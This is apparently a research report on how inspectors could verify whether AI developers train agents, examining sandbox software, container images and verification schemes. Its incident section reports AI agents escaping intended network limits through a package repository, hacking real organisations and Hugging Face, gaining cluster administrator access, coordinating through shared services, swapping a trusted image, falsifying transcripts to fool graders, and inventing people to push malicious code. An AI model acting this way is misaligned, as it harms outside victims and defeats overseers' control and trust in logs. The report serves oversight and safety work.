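A developer's changes to standard isolation software can reveal more than the software itself. AgentENV uses a modified version of Firecracker that can list the parts of memory that have changed since the last checkpoint, which reduces the work needed for frequent pauses. Standard Firecracker has no request for such a list. If an inspector found this feature, the sandbox platform would very likely be AgentENV or something derived from it. But AgentENV is now free for anyone to use, and its public code contains no training program.

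Tencent's changes to gVisor lost most of their value as evidence once they became public. More than ten of its fixes are now in the main version, so any company with a recent copy has them. Finding them would tell an inspector how recent the copy is, but not what the company uses it for.

The records behind the fixes are more useful. Tencent's engineers kept a document for each failure they studied closely, with the symptoms, a comparison with an ordinary container, the cause and the suggested fix. Such documents could show which agent tasks a company was trying to run and what had gone wrong. A company that only hosted web applications would have little reason to investigate failures in tens of thousands of benchmark tasks.

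Even a component's name can mislead without such records. Reflection uses gVisor's network code to control traffic from all its sandboxes, including those that run in Kata virtual machines. An inspector who found that code while examining a Kata sandbox could wrongly conclude that gVisor was isolating it.

Reflection's routing rules would be better evidence. The gateway that assigns each new sandbox to a cluster can send training and evaluation to different sets of clusters, based on the type of request and information about the task. With those rules and the gateway's records, an inspector could tell the two apart even if the images and isolation software were identical. The inspector would still need the trainer's records to check that Reflection had labelled the requests correctly.

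## Sandboxes believed offline that reached the internet

Isolation software limits what a sandbox can do to the machine it runs on. Separate network settings control whether the sandbox can reach the internet, and these can be wrong, as with Amazon's six pods. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had attacked real people or organisations online. Anthropic thought its sandboxes were offline, but they were connected. OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but its agents reached the internet through an internal service they were allowed to use. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

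### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic regularly runs them before it releases a model, and outside partners build some of the environments.

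Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic and a partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the configuration, and neither had noticed. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

OpenAI had a similar incident in a test by Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Its models received internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company. Several developers may use the same partner, so an inspector who finds a fault in a partner's environment at one company should test that partner's environments at the others.

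The prompt in the Claude transcripts clearly stated that there was no internet access, but a prompt only shows what its author believed about the network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is less likely to mislead a model, but an inspector can't learn from it whether a connection exists.

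Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. When it checked its internal evaluations, it found more misconfigured sandboxes. Models had used these mistakes but hadn't compromised any outside system. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It didn't publish how many of those had the wrong network settings, but the overall figure is a good reason to test settings before relying on them.

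### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It searched the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day it had found the three incidents, which involved six runs.

In a September assessment, Anthropic said that this search had relied on AI agents and had missed a set of transcripts from sandboxes that also had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

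Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included many evaluations that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, as well as reinforcement-learning environments. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

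This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The developer used run-time records to find out what its environments had been able to reach, because people had misunderstood the configuration. Settings can also change after a run, while a transcript still shows what happened during it. An inspector would know far less about the systems than the developer did, and so would have at least as much reason to ask for transcripts.

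However, a transcript shows an internet connection only if the model used it or looked for it. A sandbox could be online for months without any sign in the transcripts. The six known break-ins in 141,006 runs are a rate of about one in 23,500. The share of sandboxes with the wrong network settings could be much higher, and Anthropic has not published it.

Reading transcripts at random would also be an inefficient way to find such a fault. An inspector would have to read about 55,000 of the 141,006 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including one of the six runs, each of which involved at least ten hours of active work. Testing the environments would take much less work. All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner, and runs of the same exercise normally share their network settings. One connection attempt from each environment would probably have exposed the problem.

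The inspector would have to make that attempt from every machine in the exercise, because Anthropic says the open connection was on machines that Claude accessed during the evaluation. A test from the model's starting point alone could miss it. Anthropic now wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. If they keep the results, an inspector could ask for those too.

An AI monitor that checks the transcripts for dangerous behaviour can miss it when they include the model's reasoning. During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later gave this transcript to a monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

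An inspector who wants to know whether a sandbox was online should therefore start with the commands and their results, because a model's own conclusion can be wrong even after careful checking. In another of the incidents, an internal research model tested its connection at length and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet.

Some members of the US Congress have asked for evidence other than transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar raised this again in a letter to Anthropic after the company's first answers, noting that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Network logs are one alternative, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

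The large search is also relevant to a tool-only rule because Anthropic evidently keeps a great many searchable transcripts from reinforcement-learning environments, and an inspector could ask for a sample.

### Package installation is neither online nor offline

OpenAI's sandboxes came from a container service that it used for both training and evaluation. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it controlled network access separately from the containers, and that the rules varied by job. Some jobs were meant to have no internet access, while others could install software packages or view web content through a cache, a service that fetches and stores pages.

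A company can run its own package repository instead of connecting every sandbox to public package libraries. The sandbox requests a package from the repository, which supplies a stored copy or fetches one from outside. OpenAI used a repository program called Artifactory for this, so the sandbox only had to contact an internal address.

"Package installation only" is therefore a third category:

| Network access | What an agent can obtain | What an inspector would need to check |
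|---|---|---|
| Offline | Only what is already in the sandbox or on its isolated network | Whether connection attempts fail from every machine |
| Package installation only | Software published by outsiders | The repository's own connections, permissions and logs |
| Online | Almost anything on the internet | Records of the traffic |

Even when everything works as intended, an agent that can use a package repository can download files written by strangers, perhaps including a newer release of the project it is supposed to repair. Huang and colleagues report that agents at DeepSeek obtained outside code through package sources. The repository is also a program connected to the internet, so the sandbox's isolation depends on the repository's security.

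Starting in late May, agents at OpenAI exploited flaws in a repository's software to reach the internet. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, agents used this access to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's block on direct connections worked, and on 9 July it stopped an agent that tried to make one. An inspector who read the egress rules and tested them with an ordinary connection attempt would have found that they worked as written. That check would have found Amazon's faulty pods, but finding OpenAI's problem would have required a list of every service the sandboxes could contact and the network rules for each one. Since the incident, OpenAI has barred high-risk sandboxes from "direct or transitive" internet access, where "transitive" means through another system. They may still use a cached internet service if they need it for specific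 work.

A successful test can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI rebuilt the repository on 6 July, after heavy use by agents caused an outage, and fixed the weaknesses it had found. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the repository failed that day. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached an outside website again.

The repository also connected the sandboxes to each other. Agents that were supposed to be working separately left messages and files there, and others found them. An inspector looking for persistent files should therefore check shared services as well as storage mounts and lifetime settings. Even if the mounts and settings show that nothing in a sandbox survives its deletion, notes that an agent left in a shared service can remain available to the next agent.

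OpenAI's repository stored container images as well as packages, and an agent got its own image stored under the name of a trusted benchmark image. OpenAI found no evidence that any sandbox had started from it. The image's digest would have revealed the substitution.

The early signs of trouble at OpenAI came from training. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it couldn't open them because its internet access was blocked. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get around the block through the repository, and agents in later training runs did the same. Because the task didn't match the network settings, an inspector who saw its web links might reasonably but wrongly assume that the sandbox was online.

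OpenAI had some warning from its run-time records. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was misusing the repository. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Records are therefore useful only if their readers understand them, and this would apply to an inspector as much as to a company's own staff.

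Outside records helped explain what had happened. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face said it had found the network name of OpenAI's repository during its own investigation. That name would lead an inspector to the repository, but not to a particular sandbox. Many of the sandboxes shared a login to the repository until early July, so its logs might not have been enough to tell them apart.

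In response, OpenAI required microVMs for all jobs on the container service, at first blocked all their outgoing traffic, and later removed the repository from the service. An inspector who visited in August would have seen different isolation software and network rules from those in use in June. These differences would have resulted from the incident, so they would not have been evidence that OpenAI had changed what it was training.

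### Internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The network settings accurately reflected the agents' internet access, which AISI had given them so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a skilled human attacker's. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

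In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. No agent broke out of its sandbox, since the sandboxes already had internet access.

An inspector could have learned from the configuration that these sandboxes were online, but not what the agents were doing there. AISI found out from its network traffic on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. Within minutes the evaluation team was reviewing the agent's activity, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, so traffic monitoring revealed them in about three days, even though AISI hadn't designed it for evaluations.

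These sandboxes are another example of why internet access is weak evidence of training. They had autonomous agents and a full internet connection, but AISI was only evaluating the models.

AISI now plans to require its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. If they write these justifications down, an inspector could learn from them why a sandbox was online, which a network setting can't show. The inspector could also find possible mistakes by looking for online sandboxes with no written justification.

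### What METR and Redwood received

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its incident. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and that the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models' behaviour. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the later attacks on its own infrastructure.

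The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, where agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine researchers. They could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.

Wijk and colleagues list only these transcripts and messages as their main sources of data, and they don't mention receiving container images, sandbox configurations or network logs. This was reasonable for an investigation of how agents had behaved and why, but it means the investigators didn't independently check what the sandboxes could reach. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before its publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the public description of the network settings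 comes from OpenAI itself.

The investigators' findings depended heavily on which transcripts they had. By the second visit, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. An analysis showed that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They learned only from this larger set that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts.

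To check whether the larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action in 93 cases and a likely author in another six. An inspector with a log of sandbox launches, such as one kept at DeepSeek's gateway, could similarly pick launches at random and ask for the matching transcripts. If many were missing, the inspector would know that the developer's selection was incomplete.

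Even this limited material was too much for three people to read. Most of the transcripts were very long, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse them. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An inspector with millions of transcripts would face the same difficulty and might want to use a model from a different developer.

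METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader in some respects. Anthropic has promised access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and its employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

Many of the agents at OpenAI wanted to change their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether an agent had obtained its flag in the permitted way. Some found ways to make a transcript show a false result for a command. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

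Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with such changes, about 7% of those they evaluated. All the changes they found were small tests and easy to recognise. They saw no sign of more ambitious forgeries, but a good enough one might not be visible in a transcript.

OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may be compatible. A logging system can store exactly what it receives from a sandbox, but the record will still be false if an agent falsified the result beforehand. Confirming that nobody edited the log afterwards would not rule this out.

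Some agents also edited log files inside their own containers. This didn't affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. Keeping transcripts outside the sandbox therefore helps protect them, but it doesn't help with results that an agent falsifies before they leave the sandbox. To check those, an inspector would need to compare the transcript with a second record that the agent can't control, such as network traffic measured outside the sandbox.

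OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the repository. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had made significant changes or deletions to the messages, but they couldn't rule it out. They would have had less reason for doubt if OpenAI had copied each message to a separate system as it appeared.

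## Slimmed images, and training without images

Developers routinely remove files from their images, either to save storage or to keep answers away from the model. Some researchers have trained coding agents without a separate image for each task. Their results help show which evidence a developer could easily remove and which they would struggle to train without, although none of them was trying to hide anything from an inspector.

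### Deleted files and old commands

Deleting a file from an image often leaves a copy behind. Each build instruction that changes files adds a new layer, and later instructions can't alter the layers below. If one instruction adds an installer and a later one deletes it, the later layer gets only a small marker that hides the installer. A program in the container can't see the file any more, but anyone who has the image can extract it from the lower layer. The marker also records the hidden file's name and location.

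Changed files behave similarly. LogicStar explains that changing one line of a file puts a complete new copy in the upper layer and leaves the old version below. In Epoch AI's slimmed SWE-bench images, for example, the engineer saved space by putting a copy of each project's newest code in a layer that many tasks share. Each task's own layer then takes the project back to the right commit. A model in the Django container sees the old files, but an inspector who opened the shared layer would find the code as it stood when Epoch AI built the image, which should already include the fix.

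If one build instruction both creates and deletes a file, no layer contains it, because Docker saves the layer only when the instruction has finished. The Django image's `setup_env.sh`, which runs in a single instruction, writes a list of Python packages to a file, installs the packages and deletes the file. But the list is also in the script itself, which is still in the image.

An image's settings also include its build history, which records the text and date of each build instruction. In the Django image, an inspector could read the full command that creates the "nonroot" account. If a later instruction deleted the account, the history would contain both commands. Docker lets users download these settings without the layers, so an inspector could read the histories of 100,000 images without copying terabytes of files.

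Some developers merge layers, which can remove these copies. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek keeps the deletion markers when it merges neighbouring layers, because files in the layers below must stay hidden. If one of the merged layers added a file and another deleted it, the merge would presumably remove the file permanently.

### What people leave in by accident

Studies of leaked passwords and keys give some idea of how often builders leave things in images that they would want to remove. Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, examined 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the largest public registry, and from 8,076 private registries that anyone on the internet could reach. They searched the files in 1.6 million layers, as well as the images' environment variables, for text formatted like a private key or a password for an online service,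 then filtered out test keys, documentation examples and other false matches.

They found secrets that passed the filters in 8.5% of the images, including 52,107 different private keys. Because they searched each layer separately, a key that a later instruction had deleted would still have counted. The rate was 9.0% on Docker Hub and 6.3% in the private registries, whose images are probably a better comparison for an AI developer's own.

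Many of these builders probably didn't know the keys were there. About 30% of the private keys were in layers where the builder had installed OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, which generates a key during installation. Such a key is random, so two images with the same key almost certainly have a common origin. An inspector could use the key to link images even if someone had renamed them.

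An inspector who has many images is more likely to find a revealing leftover. If each image independently had an 8.5% chance of containing one, the chance that 50 images were all clean would be only about 1%. The actual chance is probably higher, because developers build task images from templates, so a leftover tends to be in all of them or in none.

Dahlmanns and colleagues did not look for traces of agent training. These traces may well be more common than leaked keys, because an honest developer has a strong reason to remove keys but often no reason to remove a setup script. This inference wouldn't apply to a developer who expected an inspection.

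An automated search also produces false alarms. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) scanned 52,895 images that account for 84.7% of all recorded Docker Hub downloads. TruffleHog, a program that searches for secrets, flagged 76.9% of the images. The researchers checked 1,100 random hits by hand, and only three looked like working credentials. About 60% of the hits were package checksums and operating-system data.

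An inspector who searched images for words such as "agent" or "reward" could have the same problem, because "agent" also appears in the names of ordinary monitoring and login programs. The inspector would need to check a random sample of the hits by hand before reporting how many images contained signs of training.

Using more than one program would also be sensible. Kapelinski and colleagues ran three scanners for known security flaws, and only 2.7% of the distinct flaws appeared in all three sets of results. One scanner failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because several copies of it competed for the same cache.

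### How engineers shrink images

Engineers can shrink a set of images by sharing files between them or by deleting files. Sharing removes very little evidence. Epoch AI reduced its 2,290 SWE-bench images from 684 GiB to 67 GiB while trying to keep each image's contents unchanged.

LogicStar reduced the 500 images of SWE-bench Verified from 240 GiB to 31 GiB. It deleted installers and caches, sorted each project's tasks by date, and stored only the changes from one task to the next. This makes the images more revealing in one respect, because the last image in a chain of tasks includes the layers of all the earlier ones. Docker allows at most 125 layers in an image, so LogicStar needed two chains for Django's many tasks. An inspector who opened the last image in either chain could find dozens of snapshots of Django.

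*RepoForge* (2025) describes a training pipeline that cut storage from 1.4 GB to about 0.1 GB per task across 7,304 environments, partly by removing unneeded dependencies.

Deleting files safely is harder, because someone has to find out which ones the program needs. The usual way is to run the program and record the files it opens. In *The Cure is in the Cause*, Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2023) tested this on the 20 most downloaded application images on Docker Hub. They ran each program through two to seven typical uses and removed every file it hadn't touched. Of two existing tools, Cimplifier produced working images for only seven of the 20 programs and SlimToolKit for only eight. The tools missed files that a program had read before recording began, and some that it had used without opening them in the normal way.

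Zhang and colleagues then built their own tool, BAFFS, which works inside the file system. Whenever the program reads a file, BAFFS moves the file to a special layer, and at the end it deletes whatever is left in the original layers. This worked for all 20 images and shrank more than half of them by over 60%. The Apache web server image went from 141 MB to 7 MB.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective Docker Image Slimming Approach*, describe a tool that slims images without running the program. It reads the source code of a JavaScript project and its packages, looks for system commands that the code might use, and keeps those commands and the libraries they need. On images with a full-size base, it removed 46% to 61% of the data, and all 20 test projects still worked. SlimToolKit removed about 90%, but only two projects still worked.

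SlimToolKit broke all 20 images when they had no start command for the project. Task images such as the Django one often lack a start command too, because the commands come from the model. A tool that relies on a recorded run would probably work badly on such images, because a model may run commands that nobody used during the recording.

The two recording tools and the one from Han and colleagues don't preserve the original layers, so any copies of deleted files probably disappear, but the software the program needs remains. Apache's 7 MB image is still recognisably a web server, and a slimmed Django task would still need Django, the right version of Python and a way to run tests.

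Slimming can even add evidence. When a tool keeps only the files that a program used, the remaining files are a rough record of what the program did. If Git, a test runner and a terminal program were among the few tools left in an image, an inspector could reasonably infer that something had used them. SlimToolKit can also save data from the recorded run. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the slimmed image of the database MongoDB still contained the entries they had inserted during recording.

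### Files that DeepSeek's agents never read

DeepSeek's sandboxes use only a small part of their images. Huang and colleagues sampled images for five programming languages and measured how much of the images' data the sandboxes read. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Language | Image size | Share read | Data read |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 4.9 GB | 8.7% | 0.43 GB |
| Go | 4.1 GB | 13.3% | 0.55 GB |
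| Java | 12.1 GB | 9.2% | 1.1 GB |
| JavaScript | 9.6 GB | 4.2% | 0.40 GB |
| Python | 6.0 GB | 6.0% | 0.36 GB |

DeepSeek might not be able to delete 90% of each image without harm, because different attempts at a task may need different files, and the developer can't know in advance which files a model will use.

DeepSeek keeps the images whole in shared storage, and each machine fetches data only when a sandbox reads it. A test with 8,192 containers took about 35 minutes this way and more than an hour when the machines downloaded complete images first. A developer with such a system gains little speed from slimming images. An inspector who looked only at the machine running a sandbox might find just a small part of the image, with the rest in shared storage.

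DeepSeek also has records of which image files its tasks read. It used these records to choose 30 TB of images to copy to rented cloud machines. An inspector could use such records to see which tools the agents had used, even if the images also contained many irrelevant programs.

DeepSeek routinely cleans the environments that its agents build. An agent that builds a task may leave data behind, including the reference answer, and another agent could find it during training. DeepSeek removes this data before it saves the environment, so the data never gets into a layer. It also uses separate accounts for agents that build environments and agents that work in them. These precautions are reasonable because agents have searched the platform's logs and files for leftover answers.

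This cleaning removes some of the most useful evidence, since a reference answer stored next to a broken project would make the image's purpose obvious. But whoever scores the attempts still needs an answer, some tests or another way to judge them, so an inspector could ask for the grader's files instead. If someone has carefully removed the answers from an image, that suggests the builder expected a model to look for them, rather than that the builder was concealing something.

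### SWE-MiniSandbox: a directory instead of an image

Yuan and colleagues trained coding agents without an image for each task. Their system, SWE-MiniSandbox, prepares an environment in advance:

1. It selects the right version of Python from a set of installations that all tasks share.
2. It creates a virtual environment, which is a folder of Python packages for one project and usually takes up about 100 MB.
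3. It copies the project from GitHub, installs it and checks that the known solution passes the tests.
4. It packs the virtual environment and the project into compressed archives.

When an attempt begins, the system unpacks the archives into a private directory. Two standard Linux features then make that directory look like the whole file system to the model's commands, apart from a few system folders and the shared Python installations. The model works in a terminal session, much as it would in a container.

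For SWE-smith, the archives took up 13.5 GB, compared with 295 GB for the images. For SWE-bench Verified, they took up 89 GB instead of 605 GB. Preparing an environment took about 24 seconds, down from 89 seconds.

The researchers first trained two versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to imitate 5,000 successful transcripts. They then used reinforcement learning to train both models and an existing 7-billion-parameter agent on 1,600 SWE-smith tasks. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved before and after reinforcement learning.

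| Model | With containers | With SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 5.2% → 8.6% | 5.8% → 9.2% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 7.8% → 12.4% | 7.0% → 11.8% |
| SWE-agent, 7 billion parameters | 13.4% → 16.4% | 13.4% → 16.8% |

The final scores differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, or three of the 500 tasks, so giving up the containers did not clearly lower them. However, the models are small and their scores are low, and it is only an inference that a leading developer would get the same result.

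The method has other drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues left out the SWE-smith tasks that needed special set-up, and they warn that the isolation is weaker than a container's, so the system is less suitable for malicious code or tasks that change the kernel. With 256 environments on one machine, an attempt took 551 seconds on average, compared with 431 in containers, although the method was faster than containers again when the work was spread over two machines. A developer who wanted to train on security exercises or Android apps would probably still need containers or virtual machines for those.

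An inspector who asked only for container images and Kubernetes manifests could miss this training entirely. But it leaves other files:

- **Cached environments.** The archives contain the projects and their packages. Many file paths inside a Python virtual environment are fixed, and changing them would break it, so an archive also shows where the sandbox expected to find it.
- **Task data.** The system needs the bug reports and tests, and it uses the known solutions to check each environment.
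- **Training code.** The researchers built their system on SkyRL, a framework for reinforcement learning, and used Ray to distribute the work.

A folder of Python environments is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary software teams keep them too. Together with the task data and the training code, it would be very strong evidence. The link to training might be easier to establish than at DeepSeek, because Yuan and colleagues ran the sandboxes on the same machine as the GPUs. They also used the official container images to evaluate the trained models, so an inspector might still have found images.

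*NitroBox* keeps the isolation of a container without using Docker's central management program, and it creates a sandbox 10.6 times as fast as Docker. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 28.4 hours instead of 40.6, with the same pass rate. An inspector who listed containers through Docker would presumably not see these sandboxes. Developers could therefore stop producing some familiar records simply because they switched to a faster system that doesn't need them.

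### One plain image for every task

SWE-MiniSandbox still installs the right packages for each project, because the grader has to run the tests. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) skips even that step. Its model works in a minimal Ubuntu image with a copy of the project but none of the project's special dependencies or test programs. A second model, the verifier, judges the proposed fix without running it. It compares the fix with the human solution, writes a few questions about the code, sends helper agents to find the answers in the project's files, and gives a score.

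The researchers used the verifier to select 4,000 of 16,000 transcripts and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using either the verifier's scores in the plain image or real tests in a separate environment for each project. The table shows the share of tasks solved on three benchmarks.

| Training stage | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
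|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| After training in the plain image | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| After training with real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The final scores are close, but reinforcement learning didn't add much in either case. Real tests produced gains of 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4 percentage points, while the verifier produced gains of 1.4 and 2.3 points and a loss of 0.1. Across the three benchmarks, the verifier with the plain image produced about 60% of the improvement that real tests did. These results don't show whether the gap would stay small in a longer run that improved the model much more.

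Even so, *Dockerless* is good evidence that a developer can train a coding agent without thousands of different images. An inspector would learn almost nothing from the plain Ubuntu image. But the copies of the projects and the task data still vary, so an inspector could look for one ordinary image that starts thousands of times with a different project in it each time.

The method also depends on earlier work with real environments. Zeng and colleagues trained the verifier on fixes for about 3,700 tasks, each with a known test result. They evaluated the finished model in the usual image for each project. A developer could avoid the earlier step by using another organisation's verifier, and the evidence of that step would then be at that organisation.

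*SWE-World* describes another approach, in which a model predicts the results of running code, so an agent can be trained without a Docker environment. The model learns to do this from records of agents working in real environments. An inspector might find no task images for the later training, but there would be a second model in regular use, and possibly the records it had learned from. The agent being trained still acts and receives a result, so its transcripts would probably look much like those from a real sandbox.

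### What it would cost to sanitize each signal

These experiments measured the drawbacks of changes that engineers wanted to make anyway. They did not test deliberate concealment, so several entries in this table are inferences.

| Signal | Likely effect of removal on training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Names, tags and labels | None | Inference: the model's work doesn't depend on them |
| Installers and caches | None, and it saves storage | LogicStar's slimmed images |
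| Old layers and build history | None, though images that share fewer layers can take up more space | Zhang and colleagues for the space; otherwise inference |
| Reference answers and later commits | Beneficial, because the model can't copy the solution | Cheating that several developers observed |
| Agent tools in the image | Little or none | DeepSeek already adds its tools at start-up |
| A separate image for each task | Little for the coding tasks tested | Yuan and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues |
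| Software that the task needs | Moderate for coding, probably severe for desktop tasks | Zeng and colleagues for coding; otherwise inference |
| A large number of distinct tasks | Probably severe for a general agent | Inference |
| Repeated interaction | Probably severe | Inference, with some support from studies of multi-turn training |

The signals near the top are so easy to remove that their absence means almost nothing. They are still worth looking for, because most developers have no reason to remove them.

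However, removing labels and digests could make a developer's own work harder. The developer would need to keep the same information somewhere else, where an inspector might find it, or accept more mistakes.

The software that a task needs is harder to remove. When Zeng and colleagues removed the environments for individual projects, leading models solved between 3.0 and 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks. Those models could still read and edit the code. A model learning to use a spreadsheet program can't do much without the program or a good imitation of it, although none of these studies tested that.

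Training with fewer images does not necessarily mean training on fewer distinct tasks. Yuan and colleagues replaced the images but still trained on 1,600 tasks, and *Dockerless* also drew on a large public collection. A developer could train on far fewer tasks, as Amazon did with 24, but the model is then likely to learn those tasks rather than general skills. None of these experiments measured how much general ability a model loses when it trains on fewer tasks.

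In every system described here, the model still acts, receives a result and acts again, even when another model simulates the result. A developer could allow only one action per task, but would then be training something closer to a tool. A developer who wants a model that keeps working through long tasks probably has to let it practise over many turns, and those turns take place somewhere, whether in containers, in ordinary directories or on servers running a second model.

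## What verification proposals would let an inspector check

An inspector needs a right of access to examine images, settings and transcripts. Published proposals for verifying AI agreements mainly cover AI chips, which governments can count and track. Sandboxes need only ordinary processors, so an inspector might know where every AI chip in a country is without having the right to open a container image.

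### Access under three schemes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written at MIRI, surveys ways for one government to check another's AI projects. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras. Each data centre would keep a registry of the work its chips had done. A verifier would repeat part of that work on computers that both sides trust, and the data centre would have to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a prohibited training run. Scher and Thiergart also suggest temporary access to code, interviews with staff and programmes for whistleblowers.

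Their executive summary doesn't mention container images or sandbox settings, and neither does MIRI's shorter summary from March 2026. But a verifier would need some of these files to repeat a piece of agent training. Stored transcripts and scores would be enough to recalculate one update of the weights, but to check that the transcripts were genuine, the verifier would have to rerun the model's commands in sandboxes started from the same images. A right to rerun declared work therefore implies a right to the images, though a developer might dispute this if the agreement didn't state it explicitly.

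A bigger gap is that inspectors following MIRI's advice would not check the machines that run most sandboxes. MIRI considers most ordinary processors too weak to need monitoring for now, which makes sense for a rule about very large training runs.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, would have programs do most of the checking:

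1. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each computation. This is a short string, much like a digest, that fixes the data without revealing it.
2. The developer sends the data itself, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. A program there confirms that the data matches the commitment and checks whether the computation followed the rules.
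4. Only the result leaves the neutral data centre.

People would still inspect the hardware, and sensors would monitor it afterwards. The commitments could come from security features in some current AI chips, or from new network equipment that covers all traffic. They would cover "all code and parameters", so this proposal also includes sandbox files only by implication. The network version might capture more of what an inspector needs, because a model's commands usually travel from the GPU servers to sandboxes on other machines.

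The two reports disagree somewhat about how useful evidence from staff would be. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective for verifying many kinds of claim, and note strong precedent for them. Harack and colleagues consider such evidence too unreliable to be the only way to verify an agreement, but useful because governments could arrange it quickly. Interviews would be very useful for verifying a rule against agent training, because an engineer who builds environments knows whether the scores are used to train a model. An inspector may not be able to tell this even from thousands of images.

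*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), addresses a different problem, which is how to show that AI can't control certain functions of a machine, such as a drone's weapons. It proposes that inspectors see only the parts relevant to those functions, called verification zones. Inspectors assume that the closed parts may contain AI, and they trace whether any command in the open parts could have come from the closed ones. They also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved code so that they can spot later changes.

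The brief is about mechanical systems, but its zones could be adapted to agent training. The open zone could contain the sandboxes, images and gateway, and the closed zone the model's weights. An inspector would then see what a model did in the sandboxes, but the open zone would also have to include the record of weight updates for the inspector to learn whether anyone was training the model.

| Scheme | Code | Logs | Data centres | Staff | Sandbox files |
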